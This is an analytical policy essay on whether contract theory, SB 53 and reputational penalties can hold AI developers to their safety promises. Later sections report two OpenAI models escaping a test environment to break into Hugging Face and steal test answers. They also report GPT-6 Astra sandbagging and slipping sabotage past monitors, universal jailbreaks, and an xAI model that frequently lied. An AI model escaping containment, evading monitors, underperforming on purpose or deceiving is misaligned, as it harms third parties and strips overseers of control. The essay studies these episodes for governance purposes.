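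A case against the watchmaker Swatch fits this narrower version. Swatch had given a company called Matterhorn exclusive rights to pursue up to thirty possible shop locations and promised to review Matterhorn's applications in good faith. It then took four months to decide on an application for a shop in Vail, Colorado, and rejected it for improper reasons. The court made Swatch repay what Matterhorn had spent investigating the locations in question, but refused to award lost profits because the shop might never have opened.

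In *Tan v. Allwaste*, by contrast, a company signed a preliminary agreement to buy another, then declined to complete the purchase. The seller had failed to disclose unpaid taxes, but there was evidence that the buyer had simply decided to stop making acquisitions. The court held that a jury could treat this as bad faith, and it set no limit on damages. Gilson and colleagues think this was a mistake. A company that may have to pay for walking away has reason to explore fewer projects and to be guarded in those it does, since anything it admits could later help prove a breach. This is one way heavy legal penalties could crowd out, or weaken, willing cooperation.

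Regulators can use low-powered enforcement too. Intel gave computer makers advance technical information about its processors, which they needed to design their next products. In 1998 three of them complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Intel had withheld this information, or threatened to, in order to gain an advantage in patent disputes. Under a 1999 settlement, Intel could no longer withhold the information for that purpose, but it could still do so for other lawful business reasons. The commission protected an existing exchange of information without telling Intel whom to work with or what to invent.

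### Scaffolding: contracts as a shared definition of breach

Some companies write detailed contracts even though they don't expect a court to enforce any part of them. In *Scaffolding*, Hadfield and Bozovic (2016) offer a rival explanation of what such contracts are for. They interviewed people, usually senior executives, at 30 California businesses, for 45 minutes to two and a half hours. Eighteen of the businesses described themselves as innovative and ranged from a ten-person advertising agency to an equipment maker with 75,000 employees. The other twelve were small companies that made or sold things like candy, shoes and motorcycle wheels.

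Much like Macaulay's manufacturers, the twelve settled problems by the customs of their trade, which could be quite specific. A customer who ordered the wrong shopping bags had to accept them, but if a customer made a mistake in an order for clothes and the manufacturer hadn't double-checked it, the manufacturer took the loss.

The innovative companies, which wrote detailed contracts but were just as reluctant to sue, often reread what they had signed. A consumer electronics executive said of one contract that "neither party has any intent to use" it, meaning in court, but also reported citing contracts "all the time". Others used memoranda they knew were unenforceable, to make their intentions clear. They expected to punish a broken promise by ending the relationship or letting the partner's reputation suffer.

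Hadfield and Bozovic argue that these companies use contracts to agree on what counts as a breach. Informal punishment works poorly if one side sees cheating where the other sees a sensible change of plan. A bag maker can look to custom, but custom won't settle whether a new device that is twice as fast as promised, but uses three times the power, breaks the agreement. Contract law offers a way to answer such questions once they arise, because each company can ask a lawyer to apply familiar rules to the contract and the facts. Since both lawyers apply the same rules, their opinions should often agree, and each company can predict when the other will feel entitled to retaliate. Hadfield and Bozovic call this scaffolding because the contract supports the informal relationship while the partners build it.

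The contract can also help each side judge how much the other still values the relationship. One software executive treated a partner's respect for the contract as a "litmus test" of whether to continue. A partner that starts to ignore minor terms may no longer expect much from future dealings, and the threat of ending the relationship may soon stop working.

Braiding depends on the courts more than scaffolding does. If courts stopped hearing contract cases tomorrow, scaffolding could in principle continue, since companies would still have lawyers and a common body of rules. Braiding would be hard to sustain, at least among strangers, because nothing would stop a new partner from taking confidential information and leaving. But the theories are compatible, and a single contract could serve both purposes. Hadfield and Bozovic themselves expect companies to keep the option of suing over terms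 that are cheap to enforce, such as a formula for sharing revenue.

Their evidence shows that some companies use contracts this way, but not how many. They found some companies through personal contacts, all the non-innovative ones were small, and they did not collect the contracts themselves. *Beyond Relational Contracts* (Bernstein 2016) adds some support from a different setting. It found that the master agreements between midwestern manufacturers and their suppliers mostly do not aim to create legal obligations, and instead make room for the parties to govern themselves.

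Lawyers may narrow a disagreement, but it is less clear that legal reasoning settles the hard cases. One of Hadfield and Bozovic's interviewees described a contract under which a company could not use its partner's technology to improve its own. The interviewee wondered whether fixing a bug counted as an improvement. Asked how the parties resolved this, the interviewee answered, "It's really not."

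In legal reasoning, a plaintiff who can't prove a breach also loses by default, and the conduct counts as "not breach". Hadfield and Bozovic consider this an advantage because it means that law always gives an answer. The default does little harm when a promise is precise, but it favors whoever made the promise when the wording is hedged, as in an AI developer's promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Scaffolding makes informal punishment more predictable, but it may also make it rarer, because partners who adopt the lawyers' answer might excuse conduct that they would have punished on their own judgment.

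### Jennejohn's objections

Matthew Jennejohn, a law professor who helped with the research for Gilson and colleagues' first article on the subject, has become their most persistent critic. In *The Private Order of Innovation Networks* (2015), he examined a broad range of alliance agreements, contracts under which companies develop technology together. Many had no braiding mechanisms, even where the theory predicts them.

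Jennejohn's explanation is that Gilson and colleagues consider only one danger, that a partner will behave opportunistically, as in hold-up. Companies that work together face several others, and they combine contract terms to suit the particular dangers they face. For example, two honest companies can still fail because they coordinate badly. A joint committee might therefore exist mainly to stop engineers from designing parts that don't fit together, rather than to build trust.

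One reply is that a committee can do both, because engineers who meet every month to coordinate their designs will also learn whether their counterparts are honest and competent, whatever the clause was meant to do. Researchers can't tell from a contract's text which effect matters more. They would have to compare how partners behave with and without such committees, and neither side of this debate has done so.

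The missing clauses are harder to reconcile with the theory. Gilson and colleagues never claimed that their prototype was typical, but they did claim that companies respond to high uncertainty by braiding. Their later article, *Text and Context*, treats braiding as one approach among many, and argues that the choice depends on how uncertain a market is and on its "thickness" (roughly, how many similar deals take place in it). This makes the theory easier to defend, but it also means that uncertainty alone is not a reason to expect braiding to appear or to work.

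Another objection is that the connections through which companies hear about one another also let valuable technical knowledge leak, as Jennejohn (2022) points out in *Do Networks Govern Contracts?*. According to the usual theory of informal enforcement, a well-connected company should need formal contracts less, because news of any cheating will spread. But the paper, which draws on interviews and more than 30,000 research contracts from over fifteen years in the drug and biotechnology industry, found that companies used formal contracts more as they became more connected.

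This finding weakens theories that rely on reputation alone more than it weakens braiding, which already assumes that companies need formal contracts. But it exposes a drawback of braiding that Gilson and colleagues underplay. Reports and laboratory visits let a partner judge a company's work, but they also let the partner copy it. *Lilly v. Emisphere* was a dispute about leaked knowledge, and the legal remedy mattered because the companies had shared so much. A company that doubts it would get such a remedy will probably share less, which will make its conduct harder for the partner to judge.

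Jennejohn also disputes Gilson and colleagues' reading of the case law, arguing that courts apply several legal doctrines at once to whatever has gone wrong, rather than only protecting the exchange of information. Gilson and colleagues could answer that they are partly giving courts advice, and that they themselves criticize decisions like *Tan v. Allwaste*. Even so, if judges often go further than the theory recommends, a company can't assume that its frank reports will never help someone prove a larger claim against it.

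Jennejohn, the theory's critic, has also found some of the better evidence for it. His *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory* (2020) studies how the US military negotiates for new weapons. Normally the government writes a description of the work and a request for proposals, and suppliers respond separately. In alpha contracting, the government instead chooses one supplier at the start, and the two sides write the description, the request and the proposal together. A joint committee oversees the process, and major disagreements go to a committee of managers. Defense Department studies concluded that alpha contracting builds trust between the teams.

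The supplier in these deals has often worked with the government for years and hopes to do so again, so the threat of losing future business should already be strong. The two sides still set up an elaborate formal process. By contrast, Jennejohn describes how the Civil War negotiations for the USS *Monitor*, a warship of radically new design, relied entirely on personal relationships with naval commanders. The modern practice suggests that formal procedures can add something even where informal enforcement is available. This evidence is only suggestive, because military procurement has changed in many ways since then, and officials may want a written record for reasons unrelated to trust.

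### What braiding needs

Taken together, the theory, the cases and the objections suggest that braiding works only under fairly demanding conditions:

- The parties want to achieve something that they can't specify in advance, and each expects to gain from continuing to work together.
- They have duties to share information that a court can verify, and the information is detailed enough to help distinguish poor effort from bad luck.
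- The people who receive it have the expertise to judge it, and they broadly agree with the other side about what would count as a breach.
- They can question the other side's work, block its decisions or leave, and their leaving would cost the other side a good deal.
- Courts punish blatant cheating on the process, including misuse of shared information, but not disappointing results or an honest decision to stop.
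- The parties settle separately how to divide any gains, so that neither has a reason to hide its progress.

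## Whether AI safety laws work like braided contracts

California's SB 53 looks a little like a braided contract. It makes the largest AI developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, and it lets them decide most of the substance. But Gilson and colleagues wrote about deals between companies, so applying their theory to a safety law is an extrapolation, and they might not agree with it.

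### Where SB 53 resembles braiding

The law is based on the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Bristol-Myers had a similar reason to promise Pharmacopeia money for research that neither company could fully plan, and to read its reports every quarter.

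SB 53 meets some of the conditions for braiding fairly well. Nobody can specify in advance what will make a future model safe, and a court could easily check whether a developer published a risk summary when it released a model.

The disclosures can also be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, reports that testers found six "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably got harmful answers past one of the company's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built another in about ten hours. OpenAI had given the institute and its American counterpart early access to the model, which served roughly the same purpose as the laboratory visits in the Pharmacopeia agreement, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to give outsiders any access.

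According to Singer and colleagues, one of the design choices California faces as it begins to implement the law is how detailed frameworks should be. They expect these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. One inference from braiding theory is that frameworks should be exact about information, such as which tests the developer will run, when it will publish the results and who will review them, but can be looser about safeguards, which the developer may need to change as it learns more.

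Singer and colleagues also say that SB 53 aims to produce evidence for future laws, a purpose that Gilson and colleagues' companies didn't have. If legislators dislike the disclosures, they can pass a stricter law, and a developer may behave better to avoid that. But a legislature can take years to respond, whereas Bristol-Myers could raise a complaint at the next quarterly meeting.

### What the public can't do

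Bristol-Myers could inspect Pharmacopeia's data, question its chemists, block a research plan and eventually stop paying. The public can't do any of these things to an AI developer, and it can't sue for SB 53's penalties. If a reader asks what a sentence in a developer's framework means, the developer doesn't have to answer.

The public also gets less information. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its GPT-5.3-Codex report as a summary of a fuller internal document, which contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but readers then have to trust OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. Even the state may struggle to learn more. California alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information and redacted documents.

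Leaving an AI provider doesn't protect people either. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face could not have avoided this by buying its AI from someone else. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

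Observers disagree about how far the law provides for checking developers' claims. Singer and colleagues say that its approach empowers government bodies to check them. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. These descriptions can both be accurate, because the Attorney General can investigate but no official has to look until something seems wrong.

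Developers also have a stronger reason to hide bad news than Pharmacopeia did. Pharmacopeia would earn royalties if its research succeeded, so it gained by reporting progress. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous capability may have to delay a profitable release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

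### Why a small fine isn't low-powered enforcement

For Gilson and colleagues, whether enforcement is low-powered depends mainly on which obligation a court enforces, not on how severe the penalty is. SB 53's fines are tiny for a leading developer, but that alone doesn't make the law's enforcement low-powered in their sense.

By that definition, SB 53 combines both kinds of enforcement. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether a model can help build biological weapons, and to add "appropriate" safeguards if it can. If the developer never runs the test, or lies about the result, the Attorney General can sue it for not following the agreed process, which is low-powered enforcement. The Attorney General can also sue if the developer runs the test honestly but adds weak safeguards, because the law requires compliance with the whole framework. That would be high-powered enforcement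 regardless of the size of the fine.

A braided contract would penalize concealment more heavily and would not penalize disappointing safeguards that developers report honestly. SB 53 sets the same low maximum penalty for both. Developers therefore risk little by concealing information, and they still have a legal reason to promise less about safeguards. Anthropic may have responded to that incentive. According to Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Anthropic's legal compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

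The Attorney General could make enforcement more like a braided contract without a new law by suing over missing tests and false reports, but not over debatable judgments about safeguards. Someone else would then have to punish companies for poor safeguards.

### Who could take the missing partner's place

Business customers at least have money to withhold. A bank that spends millions of dollars a year on an AI model could negotiate for the right to see test results and to leave if it disliked them. But it would probably care more about leaks of its own data than about biological weapons. It would also find it hard to tell which developer is safer. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure when it released its GPT-6 Astra model, but notes that no outsider can say whether OpenAI's "Critical" danger level corresponds to another developer's highest level.

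Investors can often get private information, and large ones can influence the board. But they profit from an early release and bear only a small part of the harm if it goes wrong. Gallagher cites an argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing providers behind expensive training runs won't tolerate commitments that cut into returns. This seems too strong when breaking a commitment could cause a scandal that threatens the company's value, but investors are unlikely to insist on a costly test if nobody would notice that the company skipped it.

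Rival developers have the expertise to judge one another's work and a commercial reason to publicize failures. But they see little more of that work than the public does, and a company that attacks a competitor's vague promise invites the same attack on its own. Giving rivals more access would also expose the technical knowledge that developers most want to protect.

Staff come closer to being the partner that braiding requires. They see the tests, can judge them and are expensive to replace. But they are not independent, because the developer pays them and can overrule them.

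Regulators have the strongest legal powers. In late September 2026, California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' confidential risk summaries. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works there, so the office has at least one employee equipped to judge them. But SB 53 doesn't let either office block a release.

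The Attorney General bargained with OpenAI once, almost as a business partner would. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, the office investigated for about a year and a half, negotiated at length, and won concessions on safety, charitable assets and staying in California, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The state could withhold something OpenAI wanted, and the negotiations produced a signed memorandum with a named party on each side.

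One exact term in the memorandum gave the nonprofit that controls OpenAI a year to add a director who didn't also sit on the company's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline. The site accepts that this met the requirement but says it missed the intent, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The state presumably lost some leverage once the restructuring went through, whereas a drug company that pays for research every quarter keeps its leverage until the project ends.

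Bristol-Myers had the money, the expertise, the access and the right to leave. The groups that deal with an AI developer each have only some of these, so they would have to coordinate to use them together.

### An ambiguous promise: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out.

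The Midas Project said that this designation committed OpenAI, under its Preparedness Framework, to safeguards against misalignment. Misalignment means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving it or sabotaging its research. The group said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before the release and had therefore broken SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal framework, so its critics treated the Preparedness Framework as binding.

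OpenAI had already addressed this in a note in the system card, which said the company had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internally deployed model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards. OpenAI explained that it had meant they were necessary only when this capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, and promised to make its meaning clearer in future versions of the framework.

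The critics rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

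OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that can hack but loses track of long tasks is less likely to succeed at escaping or sabotaging research. But the evidence about this model was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the same card, it said that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model making new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model failed every challenge in an outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks.

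The wording mattered a great deal because OpenAI nearly conceded the facts. It wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterward, would not be adequate for the kind of report that internal deployment risks would call for. OpenAI had probably broken the framework if the critics read it correctly, but probably hadn't if its own reading was correct and its judgment about autonomy was reasonable.

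The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office has not publicly said which reading is right, so in practice OpenAI's has prevailed.

That reading later became harder for OpenAI to use. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July had reportedly worked independently for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were. By September, OpenAI accepted in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its framework required safeguards even for internal use of Astra, because of the model's cyber capability and "ability to act autonomously". The company now monitored Astra's work everywhere it was used internally and alerted staff who could stop it.

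OpenAI's explanation in February excused the company from the safeguards but also gave critics a more definite condition to check. OpenAI attributes the new controls to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's growing capabilities, not to the watchdog's complaint.

### A clearer promise: the missing risk assessments

The next dispute concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal framework since May 2026. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets out three tiers of danger for each except manipulation. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra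 in September. The Midas Project objected most to the lack of a loss-of-control assessment.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

Checking this complaint takes much less judgment than deciding whether a model has long-range autonomy, because anyone can look for the tiers in the Astra system card. But OpenAI's promise is looser than the complaint suggests. In the framework, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting". It never expressly promises to publish a tier for every category, and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

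For cyberattacks, the omission may be little more than a missing label. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its older framework, and its description of that level closely matches Tier 3 in the newer one, so readers could work out the tier themselves.

Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of it. According to the Astra card, when testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Under the newer framework, a model reaches Tier 2 if it matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. A reader might well wonder whether Astra had reached Tier 2, but OpenAI didn't say in the card.

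The law also gives the Attorney General a fairly simple way to pursue the question. Loss of control counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so if OpenAI assessed it for a new model, the company had to publish a summary. If OpenAI did not assess the risk, it probably broke its framework, which says the company currently estimates it. OpenAI could answer that the card's alignment section is the summary, or that it published one elsewhere. A request for the original assessment would do much to settle the matter. This argument is an inference from the law and the framework, and no court has considered it.

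Publicity alone did not get OpenAI to add the risk tiers. By September 29, it had revised the Astra card several times, expanding the discussion of alignment and correcting some health scores, but the card's change log lists no added risk tiers.

In both disputes, OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and it did not change its position. The clearer wording made the September complaint easier to check and probably easier to prove. The February complaint depended on what OpenAI had meant and on an ability that nobody knew how to measure. But neither complaint reached someone willing and able to impose a quick penalty.

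Precise wording can also leave room for argument about scope. Gallagher recounts that xAI adopted a 50% limit on how often its models could lie on the MASK benchmark, then a week later released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

### Who decides what a promise means

Hadfield and Bozovic's scaffolding theory helps explain why the February dispute stayed unresolved, though they developed it for business partners, not AI frameworks. In that theory, lawyers on both sides can usually agree on what counts as a breach.

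Something like this happened among OpenAI's critics. The Midas Project, Calvin and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler all concluded that the framework was clear. Their agreement suggests that the text was clearer than OpenAI claimed. The evidence would be stronger if someone with no prior concern about AI safety, or a lawyer for a rival developer, had reached the same conclusion.

Ordinary contract law would also give OpenAI's explanation limited weight. Courts generally read words as a reasonable reader would, not as the writer privately intended, and often interpret ambiguous terms against whoever drafted them. It's unclear whether a California judge would read a safety framework this way. A judge deciding whether to fine a developer might instead interpret ambiguous terms in the developer's favor.

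A business partner that decides the other has cheated can stop dealing with it without a judge's permission, so each has reason to care what the other thinks the contract means. OpenAI's critics had no business with the company that they could withdraw. OpenAI wrote the promise and announced what it meant, and under the newer framework its legal department oversees the process for changing the text. Gallagher points out that there is no independent body to resolve disputes about meaning before a model is released.

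Gallagher suggests borrowing from financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to develop the methods for reaching them. In either case, developers would no longer have the final say over their own terms. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of prescribed standards, arguing that AI changes too fast for policymakers to choose the best ones. That is a serious objection to fixing technical rules in a statute, but a weaker one to letting an outsider decide what a developer has already promised.

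Such an outsider wouldn't need to write standards for the whole industry. If OpenAI had been required to explain its reading to an independent panel before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the panel could have asked for better evidence about autonomy or told the company to amend its framework first. Pharmacopeia's steering committee could use that kind of power over a research plan before the work went ahead.

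## Reputation and press attention

No independent body can decide what a developer's safety framework means, so critics who think a company has broken a promise mostly rely on publicity. They hope a company caught neglecting safety will lose business. Economists call this loss a reputational penalty, meaning whatever misconduct costs a firm beyond fines, damages and repairing the harm. In the inequality for self-enforcing promises, the penalty corresponds to the future earnings a company loses once people stop trusting it. Economists have measured it for fraudsters, polluters and banks, and its size depends heavily on who was harmed.

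### How economists measure lost reputation

The usual method is an event study, which measures how a company's share price reacts to news of its misconduct. The share price roughly reflects what investors expect the company to earn in future, so a sudden fall indicates how much they think the news will cost the company.

The researcher first has to remove the effect of everything else that moved the market that day. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, compared each firm's daily returns with a market index over the 260 days before the announcement period. This gave them α, the firm's typical return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β, how strongly its shares respond when the market does. The firm's abnormal return on a given day is

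AR = R − α − β × Rm,

where R is the return on the firm's shares and Rm is the return on the market. They added up the abnormal returns for the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after. From the resulting loss in value they subtracted the fine and any compensation, and treated the rest as the reputational penalty.

Suppose a bank worth £10 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day a regulator announces a penalty against it, the market rises 1%, so the bank's shares should rise 1.2%. They fall 2% instead, so the abnormal return is −3.2%, a loss of £320 million. Subtracting a £30 million fine and £20 million in compensation leaves a reputational penalty of £270 million.

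This remainder includes anything the researcher failed to subtract, such as the expected cost of further lawsuits or the profits from an illegal practice the bank might have to give up. Armour and colleagues tested for these lost profits by comparing misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as selling customers unsuitable products, with misconduct that did not. They found no significant difference in the losses, but they had only 26 cases to compare.

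### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Reputational penalties can be much larger than legal ones. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 cases of false financial reporting that US federal authorities opened from 1978 to 2002. On average, a company lost 38% of its market value as the news came out. About a quarter of that loss corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated. Expected legal penalties explained about 9% of the loss, and the remaining two-thirds was lost reputation. For a company worth $1 billion, these averages imply about $33 million in legal penalties and $253 million in lost reputation.

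The reputational loss was larger at firms that relied more on implicit contracts, their unwritten understandings with others. Relational contract theory predicts this, because such firms lose more when trust disappears.

By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and found that news of a violation reduced a company's share price only by about as much as the legal penalties. The first report of an allegation cut a company's value by 1.69% on average, according to a summary of the study, under the same title, by the investment company Mirova. The part due to reputation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty.

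The likely explanation is self-interest. An investor who learns that a company faked its accounts has reason to fear losing money to it again. A factory that buys solvents from a polluter still gets the same solvents, because the pollution harms the people who live beside the river and not the factory.

Armour and colleagues tested this explanation within a single country's financial rules. British regulators at the time usually announced a case only after they had established misconduct and set the penalty, so investors learned of both at once. Armour and colleagues kept 40 of the 341 announcements made between 2001 and 2011, choosing those that involved listed companies and had no leaks or other news to confuse the result. In 26 of these cases, the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, and its shares fell by 2.62% on average. Fines and compensation accounted for only 0.31 percentage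 points of this fall. The remaining 2.31% of the firm's value was the reputational penalty.

In the other 14 cases, the firm had harmed outsiders, for example by manipulating a market or failing to guard against money laundering. Its shares rose by 0.24% on average, which is not a statistically significant change. Yet the fines in these cases were larger, relative to the firm's value, than the fines for harming customers.

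Armour and colleagues report that reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of fines. Their averages support that figure for fines alone, but the ratio falls to about five when compensation is included. The sample is also small. When they restored the cases they had excluded, bringing the total to 80, the average fall after harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.32% and was statistically significant on only one of their two tests. The difference between customers and outsiders was still in the same direction, and it fits the American results.

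In a column for VoxEU, a website where economists discuss policy, they concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when a firm harms outsiders rather than its customers. A small fine weakens deterrence less when customers will also punish the firm. By this reasoning, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too low if catastrophic AI risk mainly threatens people who aren't the developer's customers.

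These studies include only firms that authorities caught, so applying them to AI promises requires some care. They estimate what happens after detection and provide little evidence about how likely detection is. In a very rough comparison for accounting fraud, Karpoff and colleagues report about 40% as many enforcement actions as firms that corrected their accounts. The British cases also came with an official finding of misconduct. A watchdog's complaint that a developer's safeguards weren't "appropriate" gives investors much less evidence and would probably move a share price less.

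### Who an AI catastrophe would hurt

Most victims of an engineered disease would not be customers of the company whose model helped make it. The nearest comparison in the British study may be money laundering, where a bank's controls fail to stop a criminal client from using its services to harm other people, much as an AI developer's safeguards can fail. Investors hardly reacted when banks were at fault in these cases.

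Customers may dislike safeguards against misuse. A biologist with a legitimate question loses time when a model refuses to answer it, while the refusal mostly benefits strangers. A developer with slightly weaker filters could therefore please its customers while raising the risk to everyone else.

Loss of control can threaten a developer's customers directly. A model that breaks out of its developer's test environment might also ignore the limits a bank sets on it inside the bank's network, so the bank has a selfish reason to care even if it never thinks about catastrophe. Reputation should therefore put more pressure on developers to make their models controllable than to stop people from using them to build weapons.

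Investors can also be victims if a developer misleads them about its safety practices. Anthropic's recent public offering makes this more relevant, because ordinary shareholders can now lose money if the company's statements prove false. Such a case would resemble accounting fraud more than pollution. But any penalty would be for lying about safeguards, so a company with weak safeguards and carefully hedged statements might avoid it.

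A large enough catastrophe would probably ruin the developer responsible, whoever the victims were. Lawsuits and new regulation could ruin it even if every customer stayed. This prospect should make developers more careful, but it does little to enforce a particular promise when managers think a catastrophe is unlikely, or when several developers' models could have been involved.

### What OpenAI lost after its models attacked Hugging Face

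The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face offers a partial test of how customers react to a safety failure. OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so economists can't run an ordinary event study, but the press has reported its revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, up almost 50% from $6.7 billion in the second. OpenAI had acknowledged the attack by July 22, so customers had most of the quarter to react. Press reports attributed the growth to new models, large price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that demand for business products also picked up.

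Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the same quarter. If the attack had driven many customers from OpenAI to Anthropic, its closest rival, OpenAI should have grown noticeably more slowly than Anthropic. The comparison is crude, because the two companies count some sales differently and launched different products, but it gives no sign that customers left OpenAI in large numbers.

A seller with a bad reputation may keep its customers by charging less, as some of Macaulay's suppliers had to, so OpenAI's price cuts could reflect a reputational penalty even if its sales kept growing. But OpenAI had a simpler reason to cut prices, since Anthropic had overtaken it in quarterly revenue before the attack.

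OpenAI's growth then stalled. At the end of November its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). Revenue was about the same as two months earlier. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the same Wall Street Journal report, adds that insiders blamed the weak launch of GPT-6.2, and that neither individuals nor businesses had raised their spending as much as OpenAI hoped. OpenAI also shrank a funding round and lowered the valuation it was seeking, though investors still valued it at $1.25 trillion. A disappointing product is a more likely explanation for the stall than the attack. The attack could have contributed, but it's hard to see why customers who kept spending in August would react to it in November.

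Revenue doesn't reflect every customer's reaction. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Chris Cagnazzi, an executive at Presidio, which sells technology to businesses, calling the incident "extremely scary." Buyers who shared his concern may have kept using OpenAI's models but monitored them more closely or asked for stronger contract terms. Such precautions could improve safety even if OpenAI lost no sales.

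Hugging Face had the most reason to be angry, but its response was fairly restrained. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. Hugging Face then asked OpenAI for complete records of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27. Hugging Face could not quickly get the information it wanted, even at the height of the publicity.

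Government buyers may push developers in the opposite direction. In February 2026, the US Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Those bans limited how a customer could use the model, so they differ from promises about catastrophic risk, but the dispute shows that a powerful customer can punish a developer for keeping a restriction.

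The Hugging Face attack is only one case, and a mild one by the standards of catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, nobody died, and most customers would have struggled to say which promise, if any, the company had broken. A worse failure, or a lie about one, might drive more of them away. But the result is close to what one would expect from the pollution and banking studies when the victim is an outsider.

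### What journalists add, and where they fall short

Press attention can still matter when customers don't leave. Reporters make it more likely that somebody notices a breach, which raises p in the inequality. They also ask companies to explain themselves, and a published explanation can later serve as a standard, as OpenAI's explanation about GPT-5.3-Codex did.

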